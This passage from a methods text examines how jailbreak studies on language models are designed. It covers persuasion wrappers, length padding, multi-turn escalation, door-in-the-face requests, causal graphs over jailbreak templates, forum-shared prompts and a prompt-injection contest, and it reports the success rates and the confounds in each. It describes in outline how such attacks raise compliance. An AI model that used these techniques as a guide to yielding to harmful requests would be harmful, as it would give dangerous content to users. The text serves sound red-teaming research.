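Meincke and colleagues ran 9,000 conversations per arm for each principle, which keeps sampling error in the replies under one percentage point, but they tested only six substances. If a principle's true effect varied across substances with a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed in the postman example, testing six would leave a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 7-point rises for liking and reciprocity. More conversations about the same six substances would not reduce that error.

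The size of the effect seems to depend on which requests a study uses. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs in their 2025 study, the average effect fell from 39 to 28 points.

For the 2026 study, they chose the substances more systematically. They grouped candidates from US lists of controlled drugs and chemicals into categories, tested every candidate in a pilot, and drew one per category from those the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This avoids a problem from an earlier pilot with GPT-4o, where 22 of 49 comparisons were stuck at 0% or had controls at 100%. The 16-point rise therefore applies to borderline requests, and persuasion might have no effect on requests that models always refuse.

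A more serious limit is that the study used only one pair of prompts for each principle, so it can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of this particular scene with a famous scientist. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle.

Together, the seven pairs better support the broader claim that persuasive details of this general kind tend to raise compliance compared with similar text that lacks them. If we treat the pairs as a random sample of persuasive wordings, the average rise is 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 26. Compliance rose in all seven pairs and in all 21 combinations of model and principle.

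But the wordings were not a random sample. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often comply less when a tactic is obvious, so the researchers had to make some tactics subtler, for instance by hiding the time pressure in a long list of dull details. Choosing prompts that avoid this reaction makes the average rise in compliance larger than it would be for persuasive prompts in general.

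The judge sorted replies into no compliance, partial compliance (some chemistry, but without key quantities or temperatures) and full compliance. The headline figures count partial answers as compliance, so some of the 16 points may reflect a shift from refusals to partial answers rather than a rise in harmful compliance. Two people checked 70 of the conversations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73.

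### Pressure on models that make clinical decisions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect of authority on medical decisions in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*. They gave 20 models short hospital cases, each with two unsafe and two safe actions to choose from. Every prompt cast the model as a hospital staff member doing a routine task. The control added no pressure, and each other version added one of six kinds, such as an order from a superior, urgency or a threat. They wrote each kind of pressure in three ways to reduce the influence of any one wording, and collected about 10 million answers.

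Models chose an unsafe action in 14.3% of the control cases and in 16.0% of the cases with an order from a superior. Rates for the other pressures fell in between. When the prompt also included a short reminder to check anything unsafe, the rates were 8.3% and 9.6%.

Omar and colleagues describe the models as consistently obedient to authority. The ranking of the conditions was consistent, but the neutral control shows that authority accounts for only about a tenth of the 16% unsafe-choice rate under a superior's order. Without that control, a reader might have attributed the full rate to the order.

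The control matches the role but not the length, because it removes the pressure without replacing it. The difference in length matters because the effect is only 1.7 points, and an extra sentence about the hospital's parking might also have changed a few answers. The confidence intervals extend only about 0.1 points either way, but they don't account for the effect of length or for variation beyond the three wordings. The task also differed from a jailbreak, since the models picked from a list instead of writing harmful instructions.

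### Controls for length

Three controls help test whether a wrapper works through its length. *Neutral filler*, such as dummy text or random words, takes up the same space but has no meaning. Unrelated prose of equal length, like the canal passage, keeps the prompt looking like ordinary writing. Moving the request from the end of the prompt to the beginning changes only its position, which shows whether the wrapper works by separating the request from the start of the prompt.

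Many-shot jailbreaking, described in 2024, places a long series of example exchanges before the request. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, ordinary prose or dummy text, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. On Llama models, the harmless examples worked at least as well as the harmful ones, and the paper concludes that length matters more than content. As prompts grew longer, the success rate typically peaked early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. This pattern depended on the instruction at the top of the prompt. With a safe instruction, models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. An experiment that varied only the filler would have missed this interaction between length and instruction.

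More recent measurements show that added text can raise or lower refusal rates. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of text before or after the task, using random tokens, unrelated fiction, related encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell. The abstract reports about 10% with 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes the rate as halving, which would be about 40%. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

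A model can refuse less often without completing more harmful tasks, and harmless versions of the same tasks show why. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero and its score on harmful ones collapsed too, because it could no longer do the work. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so refusals don't fully explain its poorer performance on harmful tasks.

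The type of filler matters too. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the filler was fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles, random tokens and, last, other task descriptions. The task descriptions came with an added instruction to ignore them, and some described harmful tasks, so this condition changed more than the length. Padding after the task also hurt performance more than padding before it. Results from one filler in one position may therefore not hold for another filler or position.

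For most models, unrelated text has little effect on whether they carry out an explicit harmful request. As a control for a different experiment, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, inserted 100 harmful requests, word for word, at random places in text from books and asked 15 models to act on the inserted material. On average, the models avoided full harmful compliance 100% of the time with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. But Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%, so length was a serious confound for at least one model despite the small change in the average.

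Their measure counts a reply as safe whenever it does not fully comply, even if the model simply failed to find the request. On harmless requests hidden in the same way, one of the models, GPT-oss-20b, produced the right objective 95% of the time with no book text and 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. Some of the apparent caution in long prompts may therefore come from models failing to find the request.

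A model may also refuse more often in long prompts even when the request is harmless. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that rest on a false premise and found that Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% to 89.6% as the prompt grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. If length also increases refusals of harmful requests, it could cancel the effect of a wrapper component that makes the model more willing to help, so the component would appear to do nothing. Comparing the wrapper with filler of the same length would reveal the component's contribution.

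Most of these prompts are hundreds of times longer than a persona passage. In the agent experiments, refusals on the two models that changed most began to shift only after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, so forty extra words probably have little effect through length alone. But Kim and colleagues found an early peak in success at 500 to 1,000 tokens, and some wrappers are that long. A short filler control is easy to add and avoids having to guess whether length matters.

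### Edits that should change nothing

A trivial edit to a prompt can change the result even when the prompt's length and meaning stay the same. Researchers can measure this effect with a control borrowed from research on survey answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion polls in the role of many different people. Its answers varied too little, so they changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona between calls, which brought the answers closer to those of real respondents.

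Any change to the prompt might have had that effect, so they also ran versions that changed only the whitespace, the punctuation or a short prefix. On one set of 13 questions, these three changes together produced 13% of the main method's improvement. On another set of 20, they produced none. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from changes to the order and phrasing.

The same control would work for a persona. The researcher varies the spacing, punctuation and opening words across several copies of the full wrapper, and measures how much the success rate varies among them beyond ordinary sampling error. If the copies differ by 5 points, a 5-point difference between the inspector and the postman is weak evidence that the character matters. Finding little variation among the copies is less informative, because paraphrasing can change a model's answers much more than spacing does.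 A claim about the inspector therefore has to hold for reworded versions of the passage as well as respaced ones.

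## Controls for order and earlier turns

A reader who cannot get the chatbot to name the novel's murderer with one message might try several. The reader first asks what the novel is about, then who the suspects are, then which of them has no alibi, and finally who did it. If the chatbot refuses the direct request but answers the fourth message, several things could explain the difference, and each needs its own control.

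| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The order of the messages | The same earlier messages in shuffled order, with the request still last |
| Having any earlier turn | An unrelated question that the chatbot answers, then the request |
| The chatbot's own earlier answers | The same user messages, with the chatbot's answers removed or replaced |
| Information added along the way | The whole conversation in one message |
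| Extra chances to succeed | Four attempts at the direct request, each in a fresh conversation |

Most of these controls change more than one thing. If the researcher shuffles the messages and lets the chatbot reply afresh, its answers change along with the order. If the researcher keeps the old answers, some will refer to details that haven't come up yet. Putting the whole conversation in a single message keeps the information and the order, but it turns the chatbot's answers into text that the user supplied. Published attacks rarely include any of these controls. Zhang and colleagues point out that these attacks usually combine message writing, retries and search budget.

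### Extra turns and extra attempts

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from the model's replies. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That figure assumes every request is equally hard. Requests vary in difficulty, so the actual rate would probably be lower. Without running five single-turn attempts per request, nobody can tell how much of the 51-point gap comes from the conversation.

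Some multi-turn attacks get most of their successes on the first turn. In *PsychJail* (2026), successful conversations took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on the target model, and the median was one.

If only the last reply is scored, a multi-turn attack that continues after succeeding may be counted as a failure, which can't happen to a single-turn attack. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) measured four multi-turn attacks and found that 4% to 38% of the conversations containing a successful reply ended on an unsuccessful one, depending on the attack, the requests and the judge.

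Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared extra turns with extra attempts on 100 harmful requests. One arm sent the direct request. Another rephrased it after each refusal, up to ten times. The third started from safe, related topics and escalated gradually over up to ten turns. The last column below is a ceiling on the success rate that could be expected from ten independent attempts at the direct request, calculated from the direct success rate $p$ as $1-(1-p)^{10}$.

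| Target | Direct request | Rephrased retries | Gradual escalation | Ceiling for ten fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Li and colleagues conclude that organizing the conversation helps more than sending more queries. But the retries added so little that they may be a poor substitute for fresh attempts. The retries seem to have taken place within one conversation, where the model's earlier refusals stayed in context and may have made another refusal more likely.

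Escalation did not clearly beat the ceiling on any of the four models. Fresh attempts would probably fall well short of that ceiling, though, because some requests are much harder than others. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing set of multi-turn prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and reported a success rate of 7% for one attempt and 34% for the best of ten. If every prompt had been equally likely to succeed, ten attempts would have given 52%. Escalation therefore probably adds something beyond extra chances, but measuring how much would require an arm with fresh attempts.

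### The same text in one message

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took five successful conversations produced with Crescendo, one of the gradual attacks in the module tests. They pasted each conversation, up to and including the final request, into a single user message. The attack generally still worked, so it did not require separate turns or earlier answers written by the model itself.

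An attacker still needs to hold the conversation first, since the pasted text includes the model's answers from it. All five conversations had already succeeded before the test, and the paper gives no success rate for the pasted versions.

To isolate the effect of the model's earlier answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues blocked the model from drawing on them while it processed the final reply. They then used a classifier to measure how closely the model's internal states resembled those for harmful text. The resemblance barely changed in some conversations but grew in others, which suggests that in those cases the earlier answers had helped make the model represent the reply as harmless. Because the model had already written the reply, the test does not show whether it would have refused without its earlier answers.

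Other attacks give different results. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) describes an attack that splits a request into fragments. Sending all the fragments in one message worked less well than spreading them over several turns, though formatting that message as a conversation recovered some of the loss. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and often found equal or higher success rates. The conversion also reformatted the text, so the new format may have raised success while the loss of turns lowered it. A control for format would put an ordinary direct request into the same layout.

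### Changing the order

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of order. Before each of 50 harmful requests, they asked a series of questions with harmfulness labels from an earlier dataset. Averaged over seven open models, the success rate was 89% when the questions became steadily more harmful, 60% when they came in random order, and 77% when they stayed mild throughout.

The averages obscure a difference between models. On the two Vicuna models, the rising order and the mild questions each succeeded at least 96% of the time, so escalation can't have been necessary. Random order succeeded less than 30% of the time, perhaps because a harmful question near the start made the models more likely to refuse later ones. On Llama-3, the rising order succeeded 82% of the time, while the mild questions and random order each succeeded less than 50% of the time, so escalation seems to have helped.

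The arms had the same number of turns, but it is unclear from the description whether they used the same questions. Order also determines which question comes just before the request, and that question may matter most. A stricter test would use one fixed set of questions, keep the last one in place, and put the rest in several random orders.

Order effects also differ sharply between models. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of steps and the final level of harmfulness the same and varied only the pace of escalation. The success rate in the last round ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. The schedule that worked best on Llama-3 succeeded 28% of the time on Qwen2.

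*THRD* (2026) shuffled conversation histories to test a defense. Attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on another, increases too small to support a general claim about order. Another option is to remove one turn at a time, which has the same weakness as removing one component at a time. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which uses this method to train an attack, warns that turns interact strongly and that a conversation with a missing turn may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

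### A refused request followed by a smaller one

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) is the most careful test of earlier turns, though its conversations have only two turns. It studies a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less. The experiment covered nine models and 60 small requests, with ten repeats in each of four conditions. The model received the small request either alone or after one of three earlier exchanges: refusing a larger version of it, answering a harmless question on the same topic, or refusing a large request on a different topic.

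The requests were mild. One small request asked which advertising agency the model considered the most complacent about known problems. The larger version asked for a ranking of every agency, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. The small request had the same wording in every condition. Two judge models from other companies scored the final reply without seeing the earlier turn, and Jordan counted a success only if both judged that the model had complied.

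| Model | Direct | After harmless question | After refused larger request | Change from direct | Change from harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +32.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 | +32.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | +39.7 |
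| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | +1.0 |

The technique helped on four other Anthropic models but backfired on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the changes from the direct condition were too small to distinguish from zero.

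The control with a refusal on a different topic shows how much of the Opus 5 gain depends on the two requests being related. Jordan ran it in a separate batch, together with new runs of the direct request and the related refusal. Opus 5 complied 27.2% of the time when asked directly, 44.0% after the unrelated refusal and 65.5% after the related one, so the total gain in this batch was 38.3 points rather than 36.5. An unrelated refusal was enough to produce 16.8 of those points (44%), and only the remaining 21.5 required a related one. Without this control, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of retreating from a larger request to a smaller one.

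On Haiku 4.5, the corresponding rates were 30.8%, 0.3% and 12.7%. An earlier refusal made the model much less compliant, but the drop was smaller when the refused request was related. Compliance was higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. The models differed mainly in how they responded to an earlier refusal of any kind. Five became less compliant after an unrelated refusal, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues gained so little from retrying within one conversation.

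### The choice of baseline

Answering a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. Measured from that lower baseline, the refused larger request appears to raise compliance on every model, as the last column of the table shows. The conclusion would change for five models, because two flat results and three falls would become gains, although two of the three falls, for GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would become only tiny gains.

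Jordan therefore recommends measuring against the direct request, which is the right baseline for finding out whether the technique helps a user. The harmless question is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether refusing something first has a different effect from answering something first.

Answered earlier turns also don't all have the same effect. The harmless question lowered GPT-5 mini's compliance by 34.5 points, while the commitment treatment in the persuasion experiments raised it by 33.1 points on the same model snapshot, but with different requests. Jordan found that a harmless question made little difference on requests from public benchmarks.

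The design lacks a condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic, as Jordan acknowledges. The harmless question was on the same topic as the final request, while the unrelated refusal was on a different one, so the two conditions differ both in topic and in whether the model refused. Adding the missing condition would separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of a refusal.

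Another problem is that Opus 5 often did not clearly refuse the larger request. Both judges scored only 57.5% of its replies to that request as outright refusals. Many of the others were partial answers, and some already contained much of the ranking. Opus 5 then answered the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. About 41 of the 65.8 percentage points therefore came from conversations in which the model had not clearly refused the first time. In those conversations, its earlier answer may have made the second one easy.

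That can't be the whole explanation. When Jordan kept only the outright refusals, the gain was still 33.7 points across the remaining 49 requests, or 27.0 points when every conversation had equal weight. But selecting conversations by their first reply can introduce bias, because requests that draw an outright refusal may differ from the rest. A researcher could avoid this by inserting the same written refusal into every conversation. Jordan proposes a related test that would insert the same refusal with and without a closing offer of more limited help. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of larger requests with such an offer, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5.

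### What the smaller request asks for

On requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, none of the six models tested showed a statistically significant gain in compliance. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but the test used only 30 requests, and the 95% interval runs from −33.3 to +6.7. Jordan attributes the difference from the main experiment to what the requests ask for. The benchmark requests mostly ask for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 requests in the main experiment ask only for a judgment.

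To test how content affects refusal, Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models received each rewritten request four times, with no earlier turn, and answered 263 of them all four times.

Regression to the mean can't explain this. Jordan estimated from the original refusal rates that, if rewriting had made no difference, the models would have answered every time for only about 29 of the 265.

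However, the rewriting changed both the wording and the content. Jordan notes that the study lacks a paraphrase control, meaning requests for the same usable material in new words. The set also excluded the clearly harmful requests. The result is not a jailbreak, since the rewritten requests are for something else.

This test also doesn't show that content determines whether a retreat works, because it involved no earlier refusal. The evidence for that claim is weaker. In a comparison across six models with one reply per condition, a refused larger request raised compliance with the smaller request by 20.5 points when the smaller request asked for a judgment or explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when the smaller request asked for something usable. With ten repeats on Haiku 4.5 alone, the changes were +11.2 and −8.4 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

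### When the prompt's author changes too

Comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks rarely keep the wording as constant as Jordan did. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) compares multi-turn jailbreaks by human experts, which succeeded more than 70% of the time, with automated single-turn attacks, which had single-digit success rates against the same defenses. The attacks differed in who or what wrote them as well as in the number of turns, and a skilled person might also have written better single messages.

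Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with MultiBreak, their collection of 10,389 multi-turn prompts. They matched the underlying requests, but a separate system, ADV-LLM, wrote the single-turn prompts. The multi-turn prompts came from models that they had repeatedly trained on successful attacks, and they added a new prompt only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its tests across several models and judges. The single-turn prompts did not have to pass this screening.

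The reported advantage of multi-turn prompts grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn prompts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates this gap, because the categories were chosen for their low single-turn success rates.

The judges add more uncertainty. On one DeepSeek model, Llama Guard scored 83.3% of the MultiBreak prompts as successes, while GPT-4o-mini scored 26.6% as successes. In a sample with human labels, Llama Guard wrongly scored 60% of the failed attacks on that model as successes.

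A smaller test in the appendix appears to avoid the screening. Song and colleagues had their trained models turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations of two lengths.

| Target | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Here the multi-turn versions gained only 3 to 13 percentage points, and on Llama the longer conversations succeeded less often than the shorter ones. With 50 requests, a rate of 8% means four successes, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

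Even this comparison changes both the wording and the number of turns, because the single-turn arm uses the original requests unaltered. To isolate the effect of the number of turns, researchers would need another arm in which the same trained models write single-turn prompts for the same requests, with the same number of attempts. They would also have to keep every prompt in both arms, whether or not it had worked in an earlier test.

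## Inferring causes from collections of jailbreak attempts

Experiments that change one feature at a time are slow and cover only the features researchers thought to vary. A quicker approach is to collect thousands of finished attempts, label the features of each prompt and see which ones correlate with success. The publisher could do this with the chatbot's logs, comparing the success rates of readers who happened to mention an inspector and readers who didn't.

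But those readers chose for themselves whether to mention the inspector. Suppose half of them are skilled at writing such prompts. They get the murderer's name 40% of the time and mention an inspector in 80% of their prompts. The other half get the name 10% of the time and mention an inspector in 20% of their prompts. Even if mentioning an inspector has no effect, prompts that mention him will succeed 34% of the time and prompts that don't will succeed 16% of the time.

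### A causal graph of 35,000 attempts

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer causes from such associations in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*. They put each of 50 harmful requests into each of 100 templates (wrappers with a gap for the request) and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models. A language model labeled each of the 35,000 replies as one or more of five types, including harmful answers, warnings and refusals. The researchers also labeled 37 features of the prompts, using fixed rules for features such as length and GPT-4o for features such as tone.

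They then applied *causal discovery*, a family of methods that try to infer from data which variables affect which. The result is a causal graph, in which each feature and each type of reply is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second. A feature with an arrow straight to "harmful answer" is a direct cause. If the inspector worked only by making prompts longer, the graph would have arrows from inspector to length and from length to "harmful answer", and the inspector would be an indirect cause.

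Pan and colleagues first ruled out some of the 1,764 possible arrows, such as those between different families of attack, which left 628. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then combined these with the feature labels and the type of reply. A neural network then learned arrow weights that let it reconstruct the combined numbers. After they discarded the weak arrows, 213 remained.

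The search allows only graphs without loops, since a feature can't be its own cause. If the matrix $A$ holds the weights of the arrows between $m$ points, the condition is

$$\operatorname{trace}\left[(I+\alpha\, A\circ A)^m\right]-m=0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Raising the matrix to a power adds up the routes along the arrows, and the trace picks out the routes that end where they began. The expression is zero only if there are none.

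### What the arrows assume

In the paper's analysis, the main direct causes of harmful answers are the type of encryption (the method used to disguise the text), a positive character, a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. Treating these features as causes requires several assumptions. The most important is that no unmeasured variable affects both a feature and the outcome, as the readers' skill did in the example above.

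Every template was tested with every request on every model, so templates with a particular feature couldn't have been given harder requests than the others. But whoever writes a template chooses all its features together. Two of the three example templates in the paper claim that the request is for academic research, and none of the 37 labels specifically records that claim. If templates with a positive character also tend to include it, the graph may attribute the claim's effect to the character.

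Causal discovery also assumes that the variables can vary separately. But encryption type covers several specific features on the same list, so a prompt can't include it without including one of them. The methods usually assume, too, that effects don't cancel out. If a persona made a model more willing to comply but the persona's length made the model more cautious by the same amount, the data would show no association, and the graph might have no arrow from the persona to the outcome.

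Even a correct arrow gives little information about what a feature does. All five main causes of harmful answers are also among the main causes of warnings, and four of them are among the main causes of refusals. The lists don't give the direction of the effects, so a reader can't tell whether a positive character makes refusal more or less likely. They also don't show interactions. In Chowdhury and colleagues' factorial experiment, the persona had a much larger effect alongside the scenario and suffix than alone, but the same arrow would represent both cases.

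### One hundred templates

Most of the 37 features are properties of the template, so they stay the same when a template is used with each of the 50 requests and seven models. The 35,000 attempts therefore contain only about 100 independent examples of those features, and fewer if some templates are variants of others.

Suppose a feature appears in half of the templates, and success rates vary between templates with a standard deviation of 20 points for other reasons. The difference between the two halves then has a standard error of

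$$20\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}} = 4 \text{ points}.$$

An analyst who treated all 35,000 attempts as independent would calculate about 0.5 points.

Treating attempts that share a template as independent can also add false arrows to a causal graph. One of the standard algorithms that Pan and colleagues ran for comparison uses significance tests to decide which variables to connect. If all 35,000 attempts are treated as independent, a correlation of about 0.01 is significant at the 5% level. But the attempts use only 100 templates, and across that many templates, two unrelated features will have a larger correlation than that by chance about nine times in ten. Pan and colleagues' own method doesn't use this test, but it learns from the same 100 templates.

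Estimates are much less certain when the analysis allows for differences between prompts. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 prompts, half of them with images, and collected 47,408 ratings of four models' replies. Using a regression that gives each prompt its own baseline, they estimate that role play succeeds 28.5% of the time (interval about 15% to 47%) and adding noise or distractions 8.7% (about 3% to 25%).

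The odds of success are about 4.2 times as high for role play as for added noise. But within a single strategy, they are about 6.8 times as high for a prompt one standard deviation better than average as for an average one. Van Doren and Ford also name refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective, although neither differed significantly from added noise. Because the prompt writers chose their own strategies, role play's advantage may partly reflect who used it and for which requests.

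### Testing the graph

Pan and colleagues ran several checks on their graph.

| Check | Result | What changed in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with two other algorithms | 174 and 381 arrows, against 213 | Nothing |
| Shuffle the link between features and replies | Arrows fell from 213 to 78 | Nothing |
| Rewrite prompts to strengthen a supposed cause | Success rose by 0.7 to 4.4 points on their own data | The wording of the prompt |
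| Add meaningless padding | Success changed by −0.5 to +1.0 points | Length, by about 7 tokens |

The other algorithms worked from the same templates, so agreement with them could come from quirks in that data. Shuffling destroys every association between features and replies, causal or not, so the fall in arrows shows that the original data contained associations, as the skilled readers' logs would have. Shuffling outcomes between whole templates would be a stricter test, because it would show how many arrows arise by chance from only 100 examples.

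Rewriting is the only check that intervenes on the supposed causes. Success rose in all 12 combinations of four models and three sets of requests, by as much as 15.8 points on a public benchmark. But a language model did the rewriting, and it could have changed tone, vocabulary and other features along with the intended one. The padding control, which used two of the models, makes length an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the other changes. A test for those would have the same language model strengthen a feature that has no arrow to harmful answers in the graph. If success rose just as much, using the graph to choose features would have had no benefit.

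The smallest gain, 0.7 points, is also weak evidence by itself, because it would be about five attempts if the 5,000 held-out attempts were spread evenly over the seven models. None of the checks changes one of the supposed causes alone, so the study's list is better read as candidates for ablation than as established direct causes.

### Prompts that people kept and copied

That study at least tested each template with every request. Prompts from public forums are usually a selected sample, because people share the ones that worked. This selection exaggerates success and can create relationships between components that don't exist among all attempts.

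Suppose readers send 200 prompts of each of the four kinds in the earlier example, and a forum keeps only the successes. At that example's rates, the forum will hold 10 direct requests, 80 prompts with only the inspector, 116 with only the book club and 120 with both. Readers included the inspector in half of the prompts they sent, both with and without the book club. In the forum, however, he appears in 89% of the prompts without the club and only 51% of those with it, which makes it look as if readers use him mainly as a substitute for the club.

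Copying also makes it harder to infer causes from these collections. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them into 131 families by similarity of wording. The larger families lasted 208 days on average and the smaller ones 42. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and acquire variants, while others soon disappear.

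If people write new jailbreak prompts by copying old ones, a useless passage in the first successful prompt will reappear in dozens of successful copies. Anthropologists face the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, because neighboring societies may share two customs only because they inherited or borrowed both. For their own tests, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of 11 large families. For working out which features matter, those 55 prompts are closer to 11 independent examples. Near-copies can still be useful, because two versions that differ in a single passage already resemble a matched pair, and a researcher could rerun both on the same requests.

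Competitions can record failures too, though entrants still decide which attempts to submit. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which people tried to control AI agents through instructions hidden in the material the agents read. Entrants held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions for judging. Of these submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of chats. Entrants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so a feature that made responses look promising could be common among submissions without causing success. The organizers hid the models' names so that entrants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

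Logs of ordinary use aren't filtered by what gets posted to a forum, but researchers still have to identify the jailbreaks in them. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian gathered 2.2 million conversations, partly from jailbreaking events, and analyzed about 104,000 of them in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the assistant's text as toxic, and as a failed one if it rated only the user's text as toxic.

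Successful, failed and ordinary conversations barely differed on 12 measures of length and complexity. The largest difference was in length. A randomly chosen successful conversation would be longer than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 60% of the time. With such a large sample, nearly every comparison was statistically significant, so Creo and colleagues rightly judged the differences by their size.

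These results can't show whether length helps a jailbreak. A polite prompt that obtained dangerous instructions in neutral language would count as an ordinary conversation, while an exchange of insults would count as a jailbreak. People may also write longer prompts for harder requests, which could hide a real effect of length.

### When the mix of prompts changes

In collections that span many months, time can affect both prompt features and success rates, because the prompts and the models both change. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts grew longer over 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. The prompts they tested succeeded 68.5% of the time on average on a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, but about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10% on the November version of ChatGPT. A researcher who pooled attempts from the whole year might conclude that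 length makes prompts fail, when the longer prompts failed because they were tried on better-defended models. Running every prompt on the same snapshot avoids this problem.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how much the mix of jailbreaks changes over time. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month dataset and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A component's average effect can also change over time, because it depends on which other components people are using.

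About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset are simulated. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from 76 wrappers on a jailbreak website, favoring those with many votes or rapidly growing support, so the measured drift partly reflects their model of how users choose wrappers. The detector separates jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones and does not identify which jailbreaks succeed. However, they assigned harmful requests at random to the wrappers that lacked one, which prevents popular wrappers from being systematically paired with easy requests.

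### Initial refusals and difficult requests

In most collections, the difficulty of the request remains a serious confound. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, had a language model hold five-turn conversations with six target models in seven languages. They counted a conversation as a success if any reply was unsafe. Overall, 54.7% of conversations succeeded, compared with only 6.6% of the 29% in which the target refused the first message. They attribute this to the refusal staying in the conversation and making later success harder.

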